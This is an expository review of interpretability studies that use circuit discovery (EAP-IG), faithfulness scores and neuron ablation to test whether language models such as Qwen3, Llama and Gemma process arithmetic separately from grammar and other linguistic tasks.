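A task consists of pairs of inputs. In one of Kisako and colleagues' pairs, the clean input is "The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is" and the corrupted input is "The answer to 13 - 4 + 9 = is". The answers are 27 and 18. Both inputs have the same number of tokens, so each token has a counterpart in the other input. The researchers also need a metric *m* that is high when the model prefers the clean answer. For this pair, *m* is the model's score for "27" minus its score for "18", before the scores become probabilities.

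The direct way to test an edge is to run the model on the clean input, replace the value that edge carries with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how far *m* falls. This takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges from one run on each input and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates gradients, which measure how much *m* would change if the input to each node changed slightly. The estimate for an edge is the change in the sender's output between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient at the receiver.

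These estimates can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with measured effects and found a weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. One reason is that a gradient describes only small changes. If *m* is flat around the clean input, the gradient and the estimate are both zero, even if replacing the edge's whole signal would lower *m* a lot.

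Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. The method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, and Kisako and colleagues used it with five blends. For a clean input *x* and a corrupted input *x̃*, the score of the edge from node *u* to node *v* is

score(*u* → *v*) = [*z*ᵤ(*x*) − *z*ᵤ(*x̃*)] · (1/*T*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*m*(*x̃* + (*k*/*T*)(*x* − *x̃*)), for *k* from 0 to *T* − 1

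where *z*ᵤ is the output of *u*, ∇ᵥ*m* is the gradient at the input of *v*, and *T* is the number of blends. The blending happens in the token vectors from the embedding layer, because there is no text halfway between two sums.

Suppose that an attention head sends a single number to a feed-forward block, 8 for "2 * 12 + 3" and 0 for "13 - 4 + 9", and that *m* rises by 1 for each unit the block receives, up to 4 units, and then stays flat. Replacing the 8 with 0 would lower *m* by 4. The gradient is zero at the clean input, so the simpler method scores the edge 8 × 0 = 0 and misses it. If the head's output rises evenly from blend to blend, it is 0, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 at the five blends. The gradients there are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so the EAP-IG score is 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, fairly close to the true effect of 4.

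Kisako and colleagues ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit for the task. The circuit therefore includes edges that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, 2.5% of the edges would be about 812.

### Overlap and faithfulness

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count shared edges. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

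IoU(*A*, *B*) = |*E*_A ∩ *E*_B| / |*E*_A ∪ *E*_B|

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, their intersection over union (IoU) is 20/180, or 0.11. Two random selections of 2.5% of a model's edges would have an IoU of about 0.013.

IoU counts every edge equally, although a few edges may account for most of a circuit's effect on the model's output. Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, circuits from the older method and from EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better. They concluded that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness.

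To measure faithfulness, researchers run the model on the clean input but let only the circuit's edges carry clean signals. All other edges carry what they carried in the corrupted run. For a task *A* and the circuit of a task *B*, the score is the average over all pairs of

*F*(*A*, *B*) = [*m*(circuit of *B* on *x*) − *m*(*x̃*)] / [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x̃*)]

A score of 0 means the model behaves as if it had read the corrupted input, and 1 means it behaves as if it were intact. The score can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out edges that normally make the right answer less likely. When *A* and *B* differ, researchers transfer only the list of edges, and both inputs still come from task *A*.

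Suppose *m* for the sum above is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. If the digit-equation circuit gives *m* = 1, its faithfulness is (1 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.60. If the circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects gives *m* = −2.6 on the same sum, its faithfulness is 0.24. The two circuits' average scores in Qwen3-8B are also 0.60 and 0.24.

In the example, the model still prefers 18 to 27 with the second circuit. Both inputs in a pair are ordinary sums, so the clean and corrupted values of *m* are probably about equal and opposite on average, and a faithfulness score near 0.5 would mean that the two answers tie. A score of 0.24 therefore doesn't mean that the model gets a quarter of the sums right, and the 0.60 scored by the circuit found for this task is only slightly above a tie.

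### Ten tasks, from sums to verb agreement

The study used 500 pairs of inputs for each of ten tasks.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digit equations | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
| Spelled-out equations | The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five |
| Word problems | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day … | 18 |
| Digits to words | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 is | two … |
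| Words to digits | The numerical formula for two times one plus three is | 2 … |
| Operator order | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 … |
| Sentence parsing | The head word of the lowest constituent of 'many students study' is | students |
| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Pronoun agreement | The mother cried because | she |
| Categories | Roses, and other | flower |

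The last three tasks are purely linguistic. The digit equations, the spelled-out equations and the two conversion tasks all use the same set of expressions, so they differ only in notation and in what the model has to do. The word problems come from GSM-Plus, and the corrupted version of each is the same story with different numbers.

Kisako and colleagues ran all ten tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their main results are for Llama and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B solved 90.8% of the digit equations, 77.2% of the spelled-out ones, and 86% to 100% of each linguistic task. The table gives the faithfulness of eight Qwen3-8B circuits on seven of the tasks.

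| Circuit | Digit equations | Spelled-out equations | Word problems | Digits to words | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit equations | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelled-out equations | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Digits to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
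| Words to digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The main result is in the top right corner, where the digit-equation circuit scores between −0.01 and 0.07 on the linguistic tasks. The edges that matter most for sums therefore do almost nothing for grammar or for naming categories. The same is true in the other models, except that Llama's digit-equation circuit scores 0.25 on verb agreement, still well below the 1.60 scored by that task's own circuit.

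### Separate states, interchangeable circuits

The circuits suggest that a model solves digit equations and spelled-out equations in overlapping parts of the network, even though a linear classifier in the 2025 study separated the two with 100% accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, the digit-equation circuit scores 0.53 on spelled-out equations, compared with 0.57 for the spelled-out circuit. On digit equations, the spelled-out circuit scores 0.61 and the digit circuit scores 0.60. The two circuits also share more edges than the circuits for most other pairs of tasks.

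Both results can be true because a classifier can distinguish two number formats by their hidden states even if the model processes them with the same circuit. An edge in a circuit means that one component's output affects another component, whatever values pass between them. "Three" and "3" can therefore produce different hidden states while using the same connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A linear boundary between the two formats is poor evidence that the model does arithmetic on them separately.

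The two studies mostly used different models, but their Llama results can be compared fairly closely because the 2025 study used the instruction-tuned version of the 2026 study's model. In Llama, the digit circuit scores 0.48 on spelled-out equations, compared with 0.51 for the spelled-out circuit. The spelled-out circuit scores 0.52 on digit equations, compared with 0.58 for the digit circuit. The spelled-out circuit transfers less well in Gemma-2-2B, where it scores only 0.26 on digit equations, compared with 0.41 for the digit circuit. Gemma-2-2B also solved only 41.2% of the spelled-out equations, so its circuit for them may not describe successful calculation well.

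Shared edges also don't show that two formats use the same neurons. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and the two formats could depend on different ones within the same block.

### The same expression with a different instruction

Kisako and colleagues report that the circuits for calculating an expression and for writing the same expression in words have no notable overlap. They conclude that the circuit a model uses depends more on the required ability than on the input.

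The faithfulness scores support this in only one direction. The digit-equation circuit scores 0.40 on writing expressions in words, far below the 0.98 scored by that task's own circuit. But the two conversion circuits score 0.48 and 0.54 on digit equations, 80% and 90% of the digit-equation circuit's own score. On this measure, the edges chosen for converting notation are nearly as good for calculating as those chosen for that purpose.

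Kisako and colleagues suspect that a conversion task needs fewer than 2.5% of all edges, so its circuit includes extra edges that happen to serve arithmetic. That would fit the conversion circuits' near-perfect scores on their own tasks. Alternatively, both tasks may need the model to carry the identity of the numbers to the last token. The conversion task requires little beyond that, because the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. For "two times one plus three", that token is "two", so the model only has to find the first number and write it in the other notation.

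The instruction control rules out the simplest account, in which the same input always produces the same circuit. It isolates the calculation itself less well. In Qwen3-8B, only the part of the digit-equation score between about 0.5 and 0.6 seems to require arithmetic edges.

### How much linguistic circuits contribute to sums

Arithmetic circuits contribute almost nothing to the linguistic tasks, but the three linguistic circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on digit equations in Qwen3-8B. The paper's main charts show these scores as 0.38 to 0.48 because they divide each score by that of the task's own circuit. The table gives the undivided scores on digit equations for all ten circuits and all five models.

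| Circuit | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit equations | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Spelled-out equations | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Digits to words | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Words to digits | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Operator order | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
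| Sentence parsing | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Pronoun agreement | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Categories | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Only Gemma shows the clear separation that the headline suggests, with linguistic circuits scoring 0.02 to 0.09. In the other four models, grammar and arithmetic may share some mechanisms, or almost any circuit of this size may move the metric some way towards the clean answer. The operator-order circuit gives some support to the second explanation. It comes from a task about arithmetic expressions, yet it does no better on sums than the verb-agreement circuit in the three Qwen3 models, and only slightly better in Llama and Gemma.

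Kisako and colleagues don't report results for random circuits of the same size, which would show the baseline score. Until someone runs that comparison, a score of 0.25 on digit equations shouldn't count as evidence that arithmetic shares circuitry with grammar or that the two are completely separate.

The linguistic tasks are also not very close to one another. In Qwen3-8B, a circuit for one linguistic task scores an average of 0.27 on the other two, and linguistic circuits score about the same on digit equations, averaging 0.25. The floor may differ between tasks, so comparing circuits on the same task is safer. On verb agreement, the pronoun circuit scores 0.22, while the category circuit scores 0.07, only slightly above the −0.01 of both equation circuits. The results fit a model with many fairly separate task circuits at least as well as a model with one circuit for language and another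 for arithmetic.

### Operator order and sentence structure

If arithmetic and grammar share circuits, the sharing should be easiest to find in the two parsing tasks, because both require the model to work out which elements group together first. In the arithmetic task, "6 + 2 * 5" and "6 * 2 + 5" contain the same numbers, but the first step is 2 * 5 in one and 6 * 2 in the other. In the sentence task, "many" belongs with "students" in "many students study", while "often" belongs with "study" in "students often study". One motive for the comparison was that some studies of people have found interactions between arithmetic and sentence structure.

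The operator-order and sentence circuits don't transfer to each other's tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit scores 0.69 on sentences, while the operator-order circuit scores 0.14. On operator order, the operator-order circuit scores 0.57 and the sentence circuit scores 0.18. In all five models, the sentence circuit scores lowest of the ten circuits on operator order.

These scores are hard to interpret, though, because the operator-order test barely distinguishes most of the circuits. In Qwen3-1.7B, the task's own circuit scores only 0.46, and all the others except the sentence circuit score between 0.42 and 0.44, including the one for verb agreement. First-token scoring may be part of the reason, because the model only has to prefer "2" to "6" as the next token.

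Edges have similar effects on sentence parsing and on some tasks outside language, though not on operator order. In Gemma, the two conversion circuits score 0.82 and 1.14 on sentence parsing, compared with 1.26 for the sentence-parsing circuit itself. In Llama, they both score 0.64, compared with 0.75. This overlap most likely comes from copying, rather than from grammar or arithmetic, because in all three tasks the model has to pick one item from the prompt and write it, or its translation, as the answer.

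A model may also not parse sums the way people do. Kisako and colleagues note that the operator-order circuit does not consistently belong to either the arithmetic or the linguistic group, and transfers poorly to calculation. They suggest that models may compute several terms at once, or rely on memory and rules of thumb, without determining which operation comes first. In that case, the parsing tasks would provide little evidence about whether structure-building is shared, because ordinary sums wouldn't require it.

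### Word problems

The 2025 classifier labelled word problems as language at every layer, but the circuits for word problems look much more like those for arithmetic than those for language. In Qwen3-8B, the word-problem circuit scores 0.99 on word problems, the digit-equation circuit scores 0.80, and the linguistic circuits score 0.23 to 0.33. On digit equations, the word-problem and digit-equation circuits both score 0.60.

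The conversion circuits do just as well on word problems as the digit-equation circuit, scoring 0.78 and 0.82, and in Llama they do better (0.69 and 0.71, against 0.60). Since the clean and corrupted stories differ only in their numbers, a circuit can score well by carrying numbers to the end of the prompt, even if it is bad at adding them. The digit-equation circuit's score on word problems therefore doesn't show that the model extracts a sum from the story and sends it to its usual arithmetic circuit.

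The models also did badly on these problems, with Qwen3-8B answering 36.8% correctly and Llama 11.4%. The metric compares the right answer only with the answer to the corrupted story, so a model can score well even when it would write a third number. A circuit for a task that the model usually fails might describe how it guesses. Kisako and colleagues treat the word problems as a side reference and warn that the low accuracy weakens any conclusion about mathematical reasoning.

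### Circuit size, full answers and agreement between models

The choice of 2.5% is arbitrary, so the researchers tried two alternatives. With the top 5% of edges, the broad pattern in Qwen3-8B stayed similar. They then used the smallest circuit for each task that had a faithfulness above 0.85 on that task. The separation between arithmetic and linguistic tasks became clearer, and the conversion circuits in particular scored lower on other tasks.

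The second check also makes the circuits differ in size. At 2.5%, the digit-equation circuit scores only 0.60 on its own task, so it has to grow to reach 0.85, while the conversion circuits score 0.98 and 0.99 and can shrink. A smaller circuit has fewer edges that could help with other tasks. The conversion circuits transfer less well, as Kisako and colleagues would expect if the extra edges served arithmetic, but size alone could explain part of the difference.

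They also rescored four tasks on complete answers, again only in Qwen3-8B and with the circuits they had already found. The pattern changed little for spelled-out equations and stayed broadly similar for the conversion tasks. On operator order, the three linguistic circuits did worse than before, which supports the suspicion that first-token scoring had overstated their performance. They did not rescore digit equations, and nobody has yet used complete answers to find the circuits in the first place. The scoring method matters for models such as Gemma 2 that split numbers into single digits, because the first token of 27 is then just "2".

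The groupings of circuits are moderately similar across models. Kisako and colleagues grouped each model's circuits by how well they do on all ten tasks, then compared the groupings using an index that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. With two groups per model, the index averaged 0.63 but ranged from 0.29 to 1 across pairs of models. Llama's grouping differed most from the rest.

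The overlap between circuits, measured by IoU, was low for most pairs of tasks, including some with high faithfulness. This suggests to the researchers that a small number of edges have a large effect on several tasks. IoU gives these edges no extra weight, so the researchers don't infer independence from low overlap.

### Grammar compared with other abilities

Hanna and colleagues had asked a broader version of the question in their study of formal and functional competence. The five formal tasks were verb agreement, pronouns, categories, the use of "ever" and "never", and the plurals of invented words such as "trult". The five functional tasks were tracking which object is in which box, remembering the colours of objects, working out who receives a gift, naming capitals, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. They used EAP-IG to find circuits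 in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with 500 examples per task, and took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

These circuits were small, ranging from 0.71% of the model's edges for verb agreement to 3.00% for object colours. They overlapped little, with a median IoU of 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. For comparison, the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43. If there were a single language circuit, formal tasks should overlap far more with one another than with functional tasks, but they overlapped only slightly more.

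*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) suggests that even within grammar, language models share mechanisms across some constructions but not others. It found one localised mechanism shared across filler-gap constructions, such as questions in which "what" stands at the front but belongs after the verb. It found no such shared mechanism for words like "ever", which normally need a negative or a question around them.

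Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they used faithfulness to group the tasks by which circuits could perform them. The formal tasks formed a cluster separate from the functional ones, though the underlying scores were low. The median was 0.11 between two different formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two directions between formal and functional tasks. The division was sharper when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of edges. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task strictly needs all of them.

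The war example requires the model to compare two numbers but not to calculate, and its circuit grouped with three of the formal tasks when the researchers used overlap. They also found a circuit for sums such as "25 + 3 =" in Llama-3 8B. This circuit had little overlap with those for the formal tasks; the average for it and a task of repeating random tokens was 0.09. It didn't overlap particularly with the number comparison circuit either, so the low overlap isn't specific to grammar. The researchers report only overlap for the sums, so the division in faithfulness, their main evidence for separate mechanisms, doesn't cover calculation. Kisako and colleagues' study fills that gap.

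The limited overlap between circuits came mostly from feed-forward blocks. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, and the edges shared by all circuits mostly connected these blocks to each other, throughout the model's depth. Removing the shared edges cut each circuit to half its size or less, but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. These edges could partly explain why linguistic circuits recover some of the model's performance on sums. But if the arithmetic circuits also contain these edges, the edges don't explain why those circuits recover almost none of the model's performance on grammar.

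### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a reason to be careful when comparing circuits. They found circuits for addition and five other tasks in five models, treating each circuit as a set of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Then they set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should hurt that task more than removing another task's circuit does. For circuits found with EAP-IG, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks.

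Li and Subramani's result doesn't refute the separation that Kisako and colleagues report, because edges are a finer unit than components, and Li and Subramani found much more specific circuits when they looked at single neurons. The unit of analysis matters enough that two studies of the same model could disagree about whether addition has its own circuit only because one counted blocks and the other counted neurons.

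The circuits found also depend on the method. Li and Subramani used a second technique, relevance patching, and found circuits that shared little with those from EAP-IG. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Kisako and colleagues list their use of EAP-IG alone among their limitations. A second method might pick quite different edges for the same sums.

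## Switching off arithmetic and language neurons

In ablation, researchers disable a small part of the model and leave the rest alone, which is the reverse of the faithfulness test for circuits. Ablation therefore comes closest to testing for functional dissociation, in which a model loses one ability and keeps the other.

Impairing a model's arithmetic without impairing its grammar isn't enough to show that it represents the two separately. For example, disabling some neurons might ruin three-digit multiplication while the model still writes "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". Those neurons may do arithmetic, or multiplication may simply be more fragile, so that almost any damage would ruin it first. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs arithmetic and spares grammar, and damage in another place does the reverse. If arithmetic were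 merely more fragile, no damage could impair grammar and spare arithmetic. Neuropsychologists apply the same logic to patients with brain injuries.

### Three ways to disable a neuron

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activity to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a sample of text. Alternative-input ablation sets it to its value on a slightly different input with a different answer. The table shows all three for two invented neurons as a model processes "86 + 15 =". Neuron A responds to the second number and neuron B to the plus sign.

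| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on "86 + 15 =" | 6 | 6 |
| Activity on "86 + 16 =" | 2 | 6 |
| Average over a sample of text | 1 | 1 |
| After zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| After mean ablation | 1 | 1 |
| After alternative-input ablation | 2 | 6 |

Zero and mean ablation disrupt both arithmetic and language neurons, but they can also put the model into a state that no real text produces. For example, if a neuron is always at either 0 or 10, mean ablation could set it to an average of 5, a value it never normally takes. If performance then drops, the cause could be this unusual state rather than the loss of the neuron's function.

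Alternative-input ablation avoids this because every value comes from a real input, but it tests something narrower. It leaves neuron B unchanged, even if the model couldn't add without it. It also replaces neuron A's information about the 15 with information about the 16, which pushes the model towards 102.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues used alternative-input ablation for the largest study of this question. Their 46 tasks fall into four domains:

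- eight language tasks, mostly grammar, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands"
- 20 formal-reasoning tasks, of which nine are arithmetic, four are logic, and seven involve computer code or simple algorithms
- nine physical-reasoning tasks, such as whether a rubber duck floats or sinks
- nine social-reasoning tasks, such as how someone feels after winning a competition

The arithmetic tasks cover sums and products of two or three numbers, in symbols and in words, and simple equations such as "19*u + 14 = 413", but no word problems. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than those in the equation and circuit studies. Han and colleagues used a task with a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

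Han and colleagues chose neurons by attribution patching, applied to single neurons instead of the edges of a circuit. Each task consists of minimal pairs, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and a neuron's score for one pair is the difference in its activity between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient. A neuron that responds differently to "key" and "keys" but has no influence on the choice between "is" and "are" therefore scores zero. They computed the scores at the last token of the prompt, summed them over all pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

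They used the simpler version without blended inputs, which could miss some neurons that matter. The ablations can't detect these omissions because they only test whether the chosen neurons have an effect.

The sets of top neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average intersection over union of 12.9%, which means the tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons. For tasks in different domains, the average was 3.0%, or about 6% of top neurons shared. Random sets of this size would average about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

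Han and colleagues disabled the neurons for one task while the model did another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. In every model, the drop was much larger within domains (18 to 26 points) than across them (2 to 4). The table breaks the averages down by domain.

| Domain | Drop on its own tasks | Drop on other domains' tasks when its neurons are disabled | Drop on its tasks when other domains' neurons are disabled |
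|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The pattern for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but language and formal reasoning showed a clear double dissociation. The cross-domain figures are averages over the other three domains, so they limit how large the effect of language neurons on formal reasoning could be but don't give it directly. Formal tasks make up 20 of the 38 tasks outside language. Unless some other tasks improved, disabling language neurons lowered scores on formal tasks by less than 0.9 points on average, and disabling formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on language tasks by less than 0.8. For the nine arithmetic tasks alone, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 2 points in either direction.

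These results are much stronger evidence for separation than a linear boundary, because switching off the neurons changes the model's answers. They also suggest that the separate part isn't specific to arithmetic. Sums share neurons with logic and with predicting the output of a short Python program, and automatically grouping tasks by the neurons they share largely recovered the four domains.

Han and colleagues suggest that models use separate neurons for different kinds of computation because this keeps the computations from interfering with one another. Predicting the next word of a detective novel, for example, may require grammar, logic and a guess at the suspect's motives at once. Separate neurons would also let a model improve at one kind of task during training without getting worse at another. This explanation is plausible, but the study compares trained models and doesn't test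 how the separation arose.

### How much a model loses

The 32-point drop for formal reasoning is partly a product of the method. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with all three kinds of ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Method | Language neurons: language tasks | Language neurons: other tasks | Formal neurons: formal tasks | Formal neurons: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
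| Alternative input | 19.6 | 0.4 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The separation appears with every method, but with zero ablation the model loses only 6.2 points on formal tasks. Disabling the top 0.1% of neurons for one formal task therefore leaves the model able to do most of the others. The larger drop shows that misleading values in these neurons can make the model answer wrongly, but it doesn't show that the model needs those neurons.

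The separation also weakens as more neurons are ablated. In the same model, alternative-input ablation of the top 0.1% of neurons cut accuracy by 18.3 points within domains and 2.0 across them. Ablating the top 5% cut it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. Han and colleagues interpret this as evidence that specialisation is concentrated in the highest-ranked neurons, which seems right. This means the model has a few specialised neurons and many more that several abilities share, rather than four self-contained modules.

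### What minimal pairs cancel

Comparing a minimal pair identifies the neurons that distinguish two versions of a problem, but misses those that both versions need equally. For example, the model has to detect that it should add in both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron that does this equally in both, like neuron B, gets a score of zero however important it is.

This matters most for arithmetic in words. In one pair, the first prompt contains "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five", and the second changes the first number to two hundred and sixteen. To solve either version, the model has to treat "six hundred and ninety-five" as one number and "plus" as joining it to the other. If the neurons that do this also process ordinary sentences, arithmetic depends on language, but comparing the two versions would largely hide that dependence. Measuring only at the last token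 hides still more, because a model can do some of this processing at earlier tokens.

The ablation has the same limitation. Han and colleagues disabled language neurons during a sum by giving them the values from another well-formed sum, so whatever the neurons contribute to reading a sum could continue almost undisturbed. Zero and mean ablation don't have this problem, and in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct they lowered scores on tasks outside language by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. So the neurons chosen for grammar do seem to be of little use elsewhere. But the researchers never selected the neurons that both versions of every pair need, so these ablations don't test them.

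There is some evidence that models have machinery of this general kind. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons that were active together, much as neuroscientists find networks in brain scans. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of their ten networks appeared 55 to 73 times in each of four collections of text, which consisted of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. Another appeared only in code. Knowing that neurons are active together doesn't show what they do, but a network that recurs in all four kinds of text is the sort that minimal pairs would cancel.

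The hidden shared processing also affects how Han and colleagues explain their results. They found language neurons in both early and later layers, and neurons for the other domains mainly in the middle and late layers. They propose that the model first parses the input with linguistic computations and then passes the result to its reasoning systems. If so, damage to the parsing should harm reasoning too. Disabling the language neurons barely harmed reasoning, so either those neurons don't parse the input for the reasoning systems, or reasoning can tolerate errors in grammar.

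One example favours the second possibility. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the answer contained grammatical errors but the physics was correct. Zeroing the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons instead produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics. However, this is a single question, and it isn't about arithmetic.

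### Similar prompts and a model that can't do the tasks

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording: sums contain numbers, and social tasks mention people and feelings. To test whether this explains the overlap, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the result with the four domains. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.12 for word counts and 0.04 for the model's own embedding vectors. The best alternative used a separate network trained to judge whether sentences are similar in meaning, and scored 0.39.

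They also checked whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains with equally similar prompts. Belonging to the same domain raised the overlap by 0.38 standard deviations after they controlled for similarity in word counts, but by only 0.14 after they controlled for similarity in sentence meaning. Similarity in meaning could therefore explain much of the pattern, although this control may overcorrect, because tasks that need the same kind of reasoning are bound to be about similar things.

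Neither check accounts for the type of answer. Minimal pairs cancel a general tendency to write a number, since both answers are numbers, but they don't cancel neurons that favour "101" over "102". Two arithmetic tasks could share such neurons and still calculate in different ways. Comparing sums in symbols with sums in words would be useful, because the answer is "101" in one and "one hundred and one" in the other. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic tasks in different formats draw on the same neurons, but they show this in a diagram of all the overlaps and don't separately discuss the overlap between these two notations.

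Their other check used GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. The model chose correctly in both versions for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal-reasoning pairs. The 3% is far below chance because the model usually preferred the same answer in both versions. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but this was mostly due to the language tasks. Without them, the difference was small and only borderline significant.

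Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on a model's ability to do the tasks, and that GPT-2's weak grouping rules out the datasets alone as the cause. The second conclusion is safer than the first, because a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 also represents the meaning of a prompt in much more detail, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning ability causes the division. A better test would compare pairs that the same large model gets right with pairs it gets wrong. By their own measure, the effect size in GPT-2 is 0.37, about half the lowest value among the large models (0.68), though they describe it as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model.

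### Language units and the problem of damaged input

AlKhamissi and colleagues had reached a less clear-cut conclusion. They chose units by activity, using a procedure neuroscientists call a localizer. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, and ranked units by how much more active they were for the sentences. A unit is one coordinate of the hidden state after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state has 131,072 units.

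Removing the top 0.125% of units in ten models caused a large drop in scores on three language benchmarks, while removing as many random units had little effect. With the top 1% removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with a meaningless string of "of" and "An". With a random 1% removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

This shows that the units matter for language, but it doesn't establish a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task given in words. On that account, arithmetic would fail too, even if other units do the calculating.

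The results probably differ from those of Han and colleagues because the language conditions differ in breadth. Comparing sentences with invented words captures nearly everything involved in reading meaningful text, while comparing "key" with "keys" captures one point of grammar. A model could need the first kind of processing to understand a sum written in words, but not the second. Both studies can therefore be right, and together they suggest that arithmetic is separate from grammar in a narrow sense, but not from language comprehension as a whole.

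To get around the problem, AlKhamissi has proposed, in an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, removing the language units from a model that accepts both images and text and testing whether it can still do mathematics presented visually. If it could, the loss of ability in text-only models would come from damaged input rather than damaged reasoning.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. They removed the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. If these units served demanding reasoning, removing them should hurt performance most on the hardest questions. This happened in three of ten models.

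### Hard sums against easy sums

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the same localizer more thoroughly, with 11 language models and five models that also process images. The hard problems added or subtracted numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy ones used numbers between 1 and 20. The researchers set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from removing random units or a "bottom" group. On MATH and two visual benchmarks, removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing random ones. On MATH, removing the bottom units did the most harm.

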